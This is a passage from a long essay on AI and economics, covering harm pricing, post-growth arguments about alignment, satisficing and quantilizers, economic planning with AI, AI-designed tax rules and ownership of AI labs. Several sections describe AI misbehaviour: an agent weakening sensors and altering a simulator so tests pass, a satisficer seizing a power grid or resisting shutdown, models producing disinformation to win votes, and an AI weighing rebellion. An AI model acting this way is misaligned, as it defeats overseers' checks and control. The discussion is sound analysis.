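Taxes, liability and tradable permits all change the price of an action and leave the decision to the developer. But a government can't use a market to find out what to charge, because harm to outsiders has no market price. Somebody has to put a value on what an electorate loses when it becomes polarised, or decide how low a river may fall.

Research can improve the estimates, but it cannot settle whose losses should count, or how much. If courts base compensation on lost earnings, for example, a developer has more reason to avoid injuring a surgeon than a cleaner. Legislators could set the same compensation for everyone, but that would also be a judgement about how to value people's losses.

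Baumol and Oates propose that the public choose an acceptable standard, such as a maximum level of pollution, and that the regulator adjust a tax until firms meet it. This avoids putting a price on every harm, but they acknowledge that it does not aim for the best possible allocation of resources. The method could work well for a data centre's water use, because the regulator can check the river each year and change the tax rate. It is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because the regulator cannot observe the risk directly and may not get another chance to adjust the tax after a disaster.

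Who sets the charge also matters. Weitzman gives the example of an agency that controls prices and a legislature that controls quantities. The agency can adjust more flexibly, but may give in more easily to special interests. An agency that set charges for AI would be especially exposed to this pressure, because much of what it knew about AI systems would come from the companies it regulated.

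## Would AI be safer in an economy that did not pursue growth?

Taxes, liability and caps change what harmful activities cost but leave the economy's overall aim alone. O'Neill and colleagues think that this aim becomes dangerous as AI advances. Their argument has four steps:

1. Today's economy pursues growth in GDP, the total value of what it produces, at the expense of human wellbeing and ecological limits.
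2. AI systems take on the goals of the economy that produces them.
3. An advanced AI system built in today's economy would therefore pursue growth, and might treat people as resources for its own expansion.
4. Societies must therefore align the economy with human values before they can align AI.

### Growth and the Doughnut

The claim that the economy is misaligned comes from post-growth economics, which includes degrowth and steady-state economics. O'Neill and colleagues give three reasons why its supporters reject growth as a goal for rich countries. Higher production uses more energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in these countries has been slowing anyway. They add that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as climate change and water use, while billions of people still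 cannot meet their essential needs.

These figures show that the economy is failing by post-growth standards, but they do not show that the pursuit of growth is the only cause. An economy that stopped growing would still exceed the same limits if it kept using as much energy and material as before.

The economist Kate Raworth combines the two kinds of failure in a diagram called the Doughnut. The inner ring is a social foundation, which sets minimum levels of health, education and other needs, and the outer ring is an ecological ceiling. A society should aim for the space between them. A gain in one area does not make up for a shortfall in another, so the Doughnut can reveal problems that a single total would hide. In a hypothetical scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also reduces land conversion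 and nutrient pollution but increases carbon emissions and water use.

### Does AI inherit the economy's goals?

The second step could mean that firms under competitive pressure build less careful systems, or that AI systems learn to pursue growth. The evidence for the first claim is much better. In the race between two developers, each gains by rushing, no matter what the other does. El and Zou found that training models to win customers could make their sales pitches less honest. They also trained models to win simulated elections, where a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric.

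Political candidates compete for votes rather than profits. A post-growth economy would still have elections, so ending the pursuit of growth would not remove this competition.

There is little evidence that AI systems learn growth as a goal. A language model might pick up enthusiasm for growth from its training text, but the same text includes criticism of growth. Models from the same company can also behave differently when resources are limited. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of AI agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 months. Agents using GPT-4o took less than half the fish in the first month and kept the stock going, while those using GPT-4o-mini took more than 70 percent and soon destroyed it. These are old models playing a simple game, but their restraint clearly did not depend only on the economy that produced them.

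Training may also fail to give a system the goal its developers chose. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that limited data, imperfect models and incomplete optimisation guarantee some gap between the specified objective and what a system does. Developers might therefore get a system that does something else, whether they trained it to raise GDP or to respect the Doughnut.

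*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to worry about almost any fixed goal defined by outcomes. In its example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The power stays on until there is a catastrophic blackout. A non-profit utility that wanted everyone to have electricity could make the same mistake in choosing the agent's reward.

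Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safe goal requires an enormous amount of information from the designer. The designer must identify enough safe outcomes to include one the system can achieve, so the minimum is roughly the number of outcomes needed multiplied by the information needed to identify each one. If identifying a safe outcome took a terabyte and only one in a million were achievable, the designer would need about a million terabytes. The basic proof assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extension assumes that the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real systems may generalise better, so the result shows how catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is.

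The result still weakens the argument that growth is a uniquely dangerous goal. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system with an imperfect goal can do some good if designers limit how strongly it optimises. Such a limit is closer to satisficing, another post-growth idea.

### Do thresholds make an AI system safer?

Satisficing means meeting several thresholds at once instead of maximising one quantity. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They find such an outcome harder to imagine if the system's task is "getting us into the Doughnut".

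But a system with a modest target can go to extremes to be certain of meeting it. Suppose an AI system has to keep a city's water supply above a minimum level and is already 99 percent sure of success. If its score is the probability of success, it can still raise that score by taking control of the power grid or preventing its operators from switching it off.

A designer could set a threshold for certainty too, such as 95 percent. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an online essay, argues that this may not be enough if a system can modify itself, because becoming a maximiser could be an easy way to reach the threshold. A commenter gives the example of a game show in which a contestant wants to win at least 9 paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer, she would take 9, so before the toss she expects only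 8.5. If she became a maximiser first, she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, which meets her target.

Other commenters point out that a satisficer already above its target has no need to change. This is little reassurance for a system tasked with meeting all of the Doughnut's thresholds, because humanity is far from meeting them and the system would start well below its target.

Several thresholds do not remove the problem. Suppose health is at 7 with a minimum of 5, and housing is at 4 with a minimum of 3, so the margins are 2 and 1. A system that keeps the smallest margin above zero meets both thresholds, so the two goals become one. A commenter suggests that several thresholds may still help, because a plan that protects many things people value is less likely to ruin something the designer forgot.

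*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends an argument about power from maximisers to satisficers. Suppose choice A can lead to either of two outcomes and choice B to only one. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. Averaged over all six orders, it makes choice A two thirds of the time, as a maximiser would. Picking blindly among the three outcomes would give the same result, so the example mainly shows that most goals are easier to reach with more options. It does not show that a satisficer would harm people to get those options.

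### Limiting optimisation

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit how hard an AI system pursues its goal. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes one called a quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by expected benefit, then picks at random from the top of the list, for example the best 10 percent. In that case, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the system picked at random from the whole range.

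Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 would cause a disaster. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of actions would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with each choice, even if all the disastrous actions were in that tenth. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary actions. Ryan Carey found in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the human examples are good enough and the score exaggerates how well the system performs. When the score understates performance, either copying people or fully optimising gives a better guarantee.

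MIRI suggests that a quantilizer may avoid building a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre within the range of ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this design when it improves itself or builds other agents. The safeguard also depends on how well designers define an ordinary action, which is hard to do for a system that does things no person has done.

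*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest technical match to the Doughnut. A user gives the system a range of acceptable results instead of a single reward. For instance, it might have to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most €1 each. At every step, the system works out which results it can still achieve, chooses among actions that keep it on course for an acceptable result, and updates its target. If several actions would work, designers can add rules that favour the more cautious ones.

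Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets any achievable target on average, provided the system has an accurate model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. But a plan can meet a target on average and still risk disaster. For example, a plan with equal chances of supplying 10 units of water and none would meet a threshold of 5. A designer could add a limit on the chance of a shortage, but would have to foresee the need for it. Much of the safety would come from the extra rules for choosing actions rather than from the thresholds.

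Another approach is to reward a system only for results within a short period. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that combining this with human approval can prevent language-model agents from cheating over several steps. A crude version would leave the system unable to plan ahead, which would be a problem for climate goals that take decades to meet. People would have to do more of the long-term planning themselves.

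The closest proposal to teaching AI the idea of "enough" is in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends training systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In its example, a system values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. Suppose the system estimates that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. If it also estimates a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day when spread over time, is enough to make cooperation more attractive.

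The approach fails if the system is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid. If it put the chance of a successful rebellion at 99.9 percent and the chance of being paid at 99 percent, no offer would be large enough. Forethought therefore proposes the approach mainly for less powerful systems, which could help people prepare for stronger ones. One of the people who proposed the approach told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

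A growth-oriented economy could use any of these methods, and a post-growth economy could still build a maximiser. But limiting optimisation usually makes a system less useful, so a company racing its competitors has reason to relax the limits. The strongest economic argument is that less competitive pressure could make developers more willing to accept a safer but weaker system, whatever goal they gave it.

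### Tools instead of agents

O'Neill and colleagues also want developers to favour AI tools, which people use for particular problems, over agents that make decisions on people's behalf. They draw on the social critic Ivan Illich, who distinguished tools that increase people's independence from those that make people dependent. One example of an AI tool is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another is the "scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without acting in it.

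A tool that only answers questions has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent with access to a bank account, but how much safer it is also depends on whether people check its advice before following it. The proposal also conflicts with giving an AI system the task of getting humanity into the Doughnut, which would require a very powerful agent. A tool could instead show a government which policies might meet the thresholds and leave the decision to people. This would avoid many of the problems with satisficing agents, but it would rely on governments to act.

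### Which jobs does AI threaten?

One argument against growth-driven automation is that it may take away work people value. O'Neill and colleagues compared two measures of how exposed 417 occupations are to automation. They used a survey by the pay-data company Payscale, in which 2.7 million people said whether they were satisfied with their jobs and whether their work made the world better. For each occupation, they averaged the shares of positive answers to the two questions.

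| Measure of exposure | Difference in satisfaction and meaning between no exposure and full exposure | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: chance that computers could do the job | 16.6 points lower | 27% |
| 2023: share of tasks AI could at least halve the time for | 4.6 points higher | 1% |

The most exposed jobs were much less satisfying by the older measure, but exposure has almost no relationship with satisfaction by the newer one. This supports the claim that AI now affects teachers and therapists as well as people doing repetitive work, but not the claim that it mainly threatens the most rewarding jobs.

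The comparison has other limits. Both rows use satisfaction data from 2013 to 2015, so they do not show whether work has become more or less satisfying since. The exposure measures also measure different things. A teacher who spends half as long on lesson plans counts as highly exposed under the newer measure but might enjoy the job more. The analysis also counts each occupation once, however many people work in it.

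O'Neill and colleagues conclude that societies should use AI for tasks people dislike, and they propose funding a job guarantee with some of the gains. Since workers in the same occupation may dislike different tasks, they would need a say in what to automate.

### Faster AI and the rebound effect

Using data up to November 2025, O'Neill and colleagues estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 METR, the research group that collected the data, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year instead of a threefold one. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first is based on tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time and the second uses 50 percent. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so a tenfold increase in task length does not make AI ten times as capable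 at everything. But progress in other fields has been fast too. O'Neill and colleagues describe AI as matching or exceeding the average person on PhD-level science questions and competition-level mathematics.

If faster progress leads to faster growth, the environmental argument becomes more pressing. AI may help factories and data centres use energy more efficiently, but this can lower costs and encourage people to use more. Economists call this the rebound effect. If each chatbot answer took half as much energy and people asked for 50 percent more answers, total energy use would fall by 25 percent instead of 50. If they asked for three times as many, it would rise by 50 percent.

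In the data O'Neill and colleagues collected, the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubled every 23 months, while the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubled every 10 months. Over 23 months, computing power grew about fivefold. If all the chips had doubled in efficiency and been used as heavily as before, their energy use would still have risen to about two and a half times its starting level. Efficiency alone has not been enough to limit energy use, which is why O'Neill and colleagues support caps. The data do not prove a rebound, because demand might have grown without the efficiency gains.

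The paper also compares forecasts of how AI could affect growth. The last column below shows how fast resource use per unit of output would have to fall just to keep resource use per person constant.

| Forecast | Yearly growth in output per person | Yearly fall needed in resources per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu: modest effect | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Goldman Sachs: widespread adoption | 2.7% | 2.7% |
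| Korinek and Suh: full automation over 20 years | 18% | 15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner: intelligence explosion | 30% | 23% |

### Objections to post-growth economics

Many economists expect economies to grow without a matching rise in environmental harm, which they call decoupling. Britain, for example, has roughly halved the greenhouse gas emissions produced on its territory since 1990 while its economy has grown. Post-growth economists reply that resource use has generally risen with output, and that cleaner energy does not solve problems such as land and material use. The table suggests that the answer depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow. Efficiency gains of 2 or 3 percent a year are plausible for some resources, but 23 percent a year across a whole economy would be extraordinary.

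Growth also helps pay for health care and safety inspections. Suppose an economy produces 100 and spends 1 on safety. If it grows by 2 percent a year for ten years, the same share will come to 1.22. An economy that did not grow could match this by raising the share from 1 to 1.22 percent, but it would have to spend less on something else. Post-growth economists accept that trade for rich countries because they think extra consumption there adds little to wellbeing. They do not call for poor countries to stop growing, but under their approach rich countries would have to settle more disputes over who gives up what.

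A harder objection is that rivals may not join. If one country gave up growth on its own, its rivals would carry on as before, just as they would if only one developer faced a penalty for rushing. Governments may also race for military power even if they do not care about GDP. O'Neill and colleagues reply that countries should develop AI together, perhaps through an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. This could help, but countries would have to cooperate and check one another's work, and changing their economic goals would not by itself make them do so.

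The argument also does not show that economic reform has to come before work on alignment, though reform may make that work easier. If AI systems become dangerous within a few years, work on alignment cannot wait for societies to replace their economic systems. In the meantime, developers can improve training and governments can penalise haste.

### Governments that adopted wellbeing goals

Some governments have tried to put wellbeing ahead of growth. Amsterdam adopted a version of the Doughnut in 2020 as a guide to city policy, and planned to halve its use of new raw materials by 2030. Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider the wellbeing of future generations, and created a commissioner to advise them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to know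 how much the law affected the decision.

New Zealand's finance minister, Grant Robertson, presented the country's first Wellbeing Budget in 2019, and the government wrote the approach into law the following year (Edwards, 2025, *Era of Wellbeing Budgets is over*). The 2019 budget included NZ$1.9 billion for mental health, which the later law cannot have caused. A government that cared about mental health could fund it without a legal duty to pursue wellbeing.

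The law required the finance minister to state which wellbeing objectives would guide the budget, and the Treasury to report regularly on the country's wellbeing. The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) found it unclear whether these requirements had achieved their purpose. It said they added complexity, because readers could not easily tell the wellbeing objectives from the government's other priorities. It recommended removing the requirements, and noted that future governments could still set wellbeing goals.

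The Treasury prepared the statement for a finance minister who wanted stricter control of public finances at a time of large deficits. The statement was not a study of whether people's lives or government spending had changed. The Treasury's own review panel found that it had not consulted widely enough, although most respondents to an earlier consultation in 2018 had supported wellbeing objectives. "Unclear" therefore means that nobody had shown whether the law worked.

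New Zealand's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) proposed the repeal. WEAll Aotearoa's *Public Finance Act Submission* called the repeal a step backward for forward-looking government, while the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, supported it. Parliament passed the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which removed the requirements from 1 July 2026 and deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading in the main law.

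New Zealand's law made ministers explain their aims but did not stop them from passing a budget that neglected those aims. A similar law for AI could make a government publish Doughnut goals while companies kept building the same systems. To change what they build, the government would have to attach consequences to the thresholds, for instance by refusing to let a new data centre draw water when the local river is too low. It would also need to measure what companies did differently, so that a later government could not repeal the law simply because its effects were unclear.

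## Could AI planning replace prices?

A government that enforced the Doughnut's thresholds could still leave people to buy and sell most goods. O'Neill and colleagues would go further and have advanced AI help allocate goods by need, with citizens voting on the options. They describe the long-standing objection to such planning as a computational one that advanced AI might remove. Economists have argued about planning for a century in the socialist calculation debate, and computation was only part of the dispute.

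### Mises, Lange and Hayek

*Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920) imagined a state that owned every factory, mine and machine. People could still trade consumer goods. If a cigar exchanged for five cigarettes, officials could learn from that rate how people valued the two. But nobody would buy or sell machines and materials, so these would have no prices. Officials might know that they wanted more electricity but not whether to get it from a river or a coal mine. One plan might need more concrete and the other more labour, and without prices officials could not add up the costs in a common unit.

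Mises accepted that prices don't reflect everything people value. Someone who calculates the profit from a waterworks can include lost tourist income, but not the beauty of the waterfall the project would spoil. Mises thought people could weigh such losses directly, provided that they could use prices for everything else.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) proposes that state managers treat the board's prices as given and use the cheapest methods. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. Suppose it prices steel at 10 a ton, and factories order 120 tons when the mills offer 100. If it then tries 12, and orders and offers both come to 110, it has found a workable price without private owners.

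Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that the answer had become simpler, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age". But he admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that actual sales would have to confirm its forecasts of what consumers wanted.

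A computer can solve the equations only if somebody supplies the right numbers. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody could supply them, because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which vessel has room on its next voyage, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose such details by lumping together things that differ in place and quality.

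The users of tin in Hayek's example respond to its price without knowing why it has become scarce, like the manufacturers who make more wiper blades when the price rises. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* stresses that this part of Hayek's argument presupposes competition and property rights. Hayek also asked what would motivate Lange's managers and stop them from cheating.

### Computing a plan

Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, point out that the early debate assumed a planning board that knew everything and that everyone obeyed. Without those assumptions, planners have to compute a plan, obtain true information, motivate people to carry out the plan, and agree on its goals.

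Computing is the easiest part of planning to automate. Suppose each unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, and each unit of electricity takes a tenth of a unit of steel. If households want 95 units of electricity, the economy has to produce 100, because generating that much takes 10 units of steel, and making the steel takes the other 5 units of electricity. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote such relationships as x = Ax + d, where x is total output, d is what final users want, and A lists what each industry needs from the others per unit of output.

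Planners also have to choose between methods of production, which was Mises's main concern. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that solving for the best plan also gives each scarce input a value, equal to how much more the plan could achieve with one more unit of that input. Planners can use these values instead of prices to compare costs. If Mises's claim is that only a market could produce such numbers, he was wrong, but the values are only as accurate as the data used to calculate them.

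A foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay repeats a Soviet economist's joke that a fully balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years. Computers have improved enormously since then. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning in physical quantities, reports that even opponents of planning no longer treat computation as the obstacle.

### Two clinics and 100 units of medicine

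Suppose North clinic has 70 patients who each need one unit of a medicine, and South clinic has 30. There are 100 units, enough for everyone, but each clinic asks for 80 to be safe. A planner who treats the requests equally sends 50 to each. North turns away 20 patients while South has 20 units left over.

A faster computer would only produce this answer sooner. If South had 70 patients and North had 30, the clinics might send the same requests, so no calculation based on the requests alone could distinguish the two situations. An AI system could do better with patient records and past prescriptions, but once records determine supplies, the clinics have a reason to change what they record.

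**Audits** make exaggeration risky. Suppose each spare unit is worth 1 to South as protection against a later shortage. Getting 50 units instead of 30 then gains it 20. If inspectors check a quarter of requests and take back any spare units they find, South still expects to gain 15. To deter it, they must also impose a penalty of more than 60 when they catch it. The inspectors must also be able to tell how much a clinic needs.

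**Rationing rules** can reduce the motive to exaggerate. If North asks for 80 of the 100 units and South asks for the 30 it needs, dividing the stock in proportion to requests gives South only 27. South therefore has to exaggerate to get enough. The planner could instead give each clinic what it asks for up to a common limit, set so that the stock runs out. South then gets 30 and North gets the other 70. Under this rule, a clinic does best by asking for what it needs if spare units are worthless to it. If South values a reserve, it will still ask for 80 and get 50.

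**Prices** discourage clinics from buying units they don't need. If a unit costs more than a spare one is worth to a clinic, and both clinics can afford what their patients need, South buys 30 and North buys 70 without anyone inspecting either clinic. But suppose there are only 60 units, South has $600 to spend, and North has $300. At $10 a unit, South buys the 30 it needs and North can afford only 30. South treats all its patients, and North treats fewer than half of its own. A planner who knew the true needs could have sent 42 units to North and 18 to South, treating 60 percent of the patients at each.

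### Can AI collect what only local people know?

AI may weaken Hayek's argument by recording more of what people used to know only from experience. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of the debate. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop the idea by modelling a business with a head office and local managers, such as a café chain. If a manager cannot pass on her knowledge, it is better in the model for her to own the café, because she then has more reason to invest effort in it. If AI can copy her knowledge to head office, central ownership may produce more, because head office can coordinate all the cafés.

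How much information head office can handle also matters. In the model, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of managers, K is the number of their businesses that head office can keep track of, and λ is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes with central coordination. If the manager worked without head office, the effort would keep a share α of its uncoordinated value. With four cafés and an α of 0.3, λ has to exceed 3 if head office can keep track of two, but only 1.5 if it can keep track of all four.

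Retailers have already used computers to centralize some decisions. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would stock. But Walmart pays market prices for its goods and learns from what customers buy. Mises similarly argued in 1920 that state-owned firms could calculate because the economy around them still had prices. The retail evidence suggests that firms can be larger and their managers less independent, but it doesn't show that an economy could work without prices.

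Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also decentralize knowledge. A café owner might leave a chain because AI can provide the marketing and demand forecasts that once required a head office. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list reasons some decisions may stay local, including rare situations with little data and people's wish to keep humans in charge.

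Other critics doubt that the missing knowledge exists for AI to collect. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues that people misjudge what kind of knowledge AI models have when they think AI has made Hayek's objection obsolete. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing the market would remove entrepreneurs, whose initiative neither AI nor careful planning could recreate. For example, records can show how many wiper blades drivers replaced last year, but not whether drivers would want a product that nobody has made yet. Planners could pay for trials of new products, but they would need to decide which ideas to try and when to give up.

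In the early 1970s, Chile tried to build Cybersyn, a planning system based on live data. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) describes how factories were to report their production to a central network while officials followed the economy from an operations room. The project ended after the 1973 military coup, so no one learned whether it could have run an economy. FEE, a free-market group, argues that even the fastest algorithms depend on meaningful economic information.

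### Carrying out the plan and agreeing on its goals

Accurate information does not guarantee that anyone will follow the plan. The foreword to Mises's essay describes how Soviet planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10 percent, a factory that spent 100 earned 10, and one that spent 150 on the same output earned 15. An AI system could compare similar factories and flag the expensive one, but somebody would still have to give its managers a reason to cut costs. If AI systems ran the factories, they might not need wages, but planners would have to make sure that they pursued the plan rather than whatever raised their scores, which is the alignment problem.

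AI helps least with agreeing on goals. It could show voters what each plan would do to hospitals, rents and rivers, but not how much cleaner a river must become to justify a longer wait for surgery. Voting directly on plans would face the same difficulties as choosing any welfare function. Whoever chose the few plans on the ballot from millions of possible ones would also have great power over the result.

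Socialists disagree about how fixed such goals should be. Aaron Benanav proposes an economy that pursues several goals at once under democratic institutions, and Autonomy's *Beyond capitalism* continues his work. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov warns against simply plugging AI models into a planning apparatus, because people discover what AI is for only after they start using it. Benanav replied in The Ideas Letter that the criteria get their practical meaning from decisions about which projects to fund and how generously. Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, denies having described Benanav's values as fixed. If goals do change in this way, a single vote on a plan is not enough, and citizens would have to keep revising both the goals and the budgets.

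More capable AI therefore largely solves the computing problem and eases the information problem where good records exist. It can help planners monitor performance, but it does little to motivate people and cannot determine what the plan's goals should be.

### A simulated contest between planner and market

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) built simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, and ran each under a planner, a market and an enhanced market with more trading. The planner had only imperfect information about demand. The overall loss score combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and environmental damage. In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the enhanced market.

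Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence that planning works better, because several design choices favoured the planner. The planner used a table of what each industry needs from the others, which the firms did not use. In a typical simulated economy, about 41 percent of sectors had no firm assigned. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

In one test, which resembles the clinics' problem, participants could exaggerate their reports but faced a penalty if an audit caught them. On average, lying left them worse off. Fernández Salguero notes that this shows only that the chosen penalties deterred the kinds of lies tested. The test does not show how the planner would cope with people who lied more cleverly or coordinated their stories.

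### Taxes and sharing rules designed by AI

Some researchers have given AI the narrower job of designing one rule for an economy in which people still make their own decisions. In 2020 researchers at Salesforce introduced the AI Economist. In their simulation, workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. A separate learning system set the income tax rates and shared the revenue equally among the workers. It learned to raise a score that multiplied equality by productivity, and its score was 16 percent higher than that of a well-known tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Some simulated workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

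The researchers then tested the taxes with more than 100 paid online participants in a simpler version of the game. The AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula did, so their advantage in the simulation did not clearly carry over to people.

A 2025 successor, the LLM Economist, used language models to play both the tax planner and up to 100 workers, with profiles drawn from American census data. Its taxes also improved on the Saez formula by the researchers' measure of welfare, but no people took part, and real workers may respond differently from the models.

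Google DeepMind tested a different approach on people in 2022. Groups of four players started with unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which then grew. Researchers trained an AI system to divide the proceeds in a way that would win votes from simulated players, which they had modelled on real ones. When new groups of people tried the AI's rule and the usual alternatives, such as equal shares, a majority preferred the AI's. Its rule based payouts partly on the share of their own money that players had contributed, so poorer players could earn a good return.

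A later study from the same line of research had an AI system distribute a shared resource that ran out if players returned too little. The system gave generously when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who kept too much. People sustained the resource better under its policy than under simpler rules. These experiments show that in small games with known rules and low stakes, AI can find policies that work and that people like. None of them tested AI-set taxes in a real country, where people can lobby, emigrate or hire accountants to reduce their tax bills.

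### Kidneys and food without ordinary prices

Some non-market allocation already works on a large scale. The United States bans the sale of kidneys, yet its surgeons transplant more than 27,000 a year. For kidneys from people who have died, a national system ranks patients by points. Patients gain a point for each year of waiting, and more if their immune systems would reject most kidneys. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest.

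This works partly because medical tests provide much of the information the system needs, and patients gain nothing by asking for more kidneys than they need. Hospitals appear to have exploited evidence that is easier to influence. Until 2002, being in intensive care moved American patients up the waiting list for livers. After a reform removed that advantage, the use of intensive care fell most in areas with several competing transplant centres.

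Computers also arrange swaps between living donors. Suppose Rosa's brother wants to give her a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and Tom's wife has the same problem. If each donor matches the other patient, a program can find the exchange. Surgeons usually operate on both pairs at once, because no court would force someone to donate after their relative had received a kidney. Exchanges account for about 1,000 transplants a year in the United States. But hospitals often match their easiest patients internally and never enter them in the shared system, so even better software could not match them. Economists estimated in 2019 that fixing this and related problems could raise the number of exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent.

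Feeding America, a charity network, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to more than 200 food banks through an auction system it adopted in 2005. Each food bank receives tokens according to local need and uses them to bid for truckloads in daily auctions. Before then, food banks waited their turn for a load, and the charity knew little about what each one already had, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank in Idaho, a major potato-growing state. The economist Canice Prendergast estimated that the change raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or about $115 million a year.

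The auctions produce prices, but a food bank's buying power depends on need instead of wealth. The clinics could use the same method. Suppose 60 units of medicine are available, and the planner gives North 420 tokens and South 180 because North has more patients. If both spend all their tokens on this medicine, the price settles at 10 tokens a unit, so North gets 42 units and South gets 18. If the tokens also buy other medicines, a clinic that bids for more of one than it needs has fewer tokens left for the others. The planner needs only a rough measure of each clinic's overall need, and the bids supply the detail. AI could help small clinics forecast their needs and decide how much to bid.

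Tokens do not pay for production, however. Donors give kidneys and food without payment, and about 90,000 Americans are still waiting for a kidney. A company that makes medicine has to pay for chemicals, equipment and staff, and none of its suppliers will accept the clinics' tokens. The planner would have to pay the company in ordinary money or plan its suppliers' industries too.

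## Can changes in ownership hold AI developers to public goals?

A government can change who owns the firms in an industry without planning the industry itself. Owners decide whatever contracts and laws leave open. For an AI developer, that includes how long to test a new model and which customers to turn away. O'Neill and colleagues propose converting the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or handing AI development to governments or an international body. They expect a developer to give more weight to people's needs if it does not have to pursue profit.

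Ownership usually combines a right to control a company with a right to its profit, but founders can separate the two. Suppose a company has two classes of shares. The founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder then gets a tenth of the profit but has 100 of the 190 votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

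### Five forms of ownership

| Form | Who appoints the directors | Who receives the profit | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder company | Shareholders, according to their votes | Shareholders | Shareholders, if the company has a mission beyond profit |
| Company with a mission-bound board | A trust or similar guardian appoints some or most | Shareholders | The guardian, by replacing directors, and some shareholders in court |
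| Non-profit | Usually the existing directors | Nobody, because it must spend any surplus on its purpose | A public official, such as a state attorney general |
| Cooperative | Members, with one vote each | Members | Members |
| Public or international laboratory | Ministers or member states | The public treasury, if there is any | Legislatures, auditors and member states |

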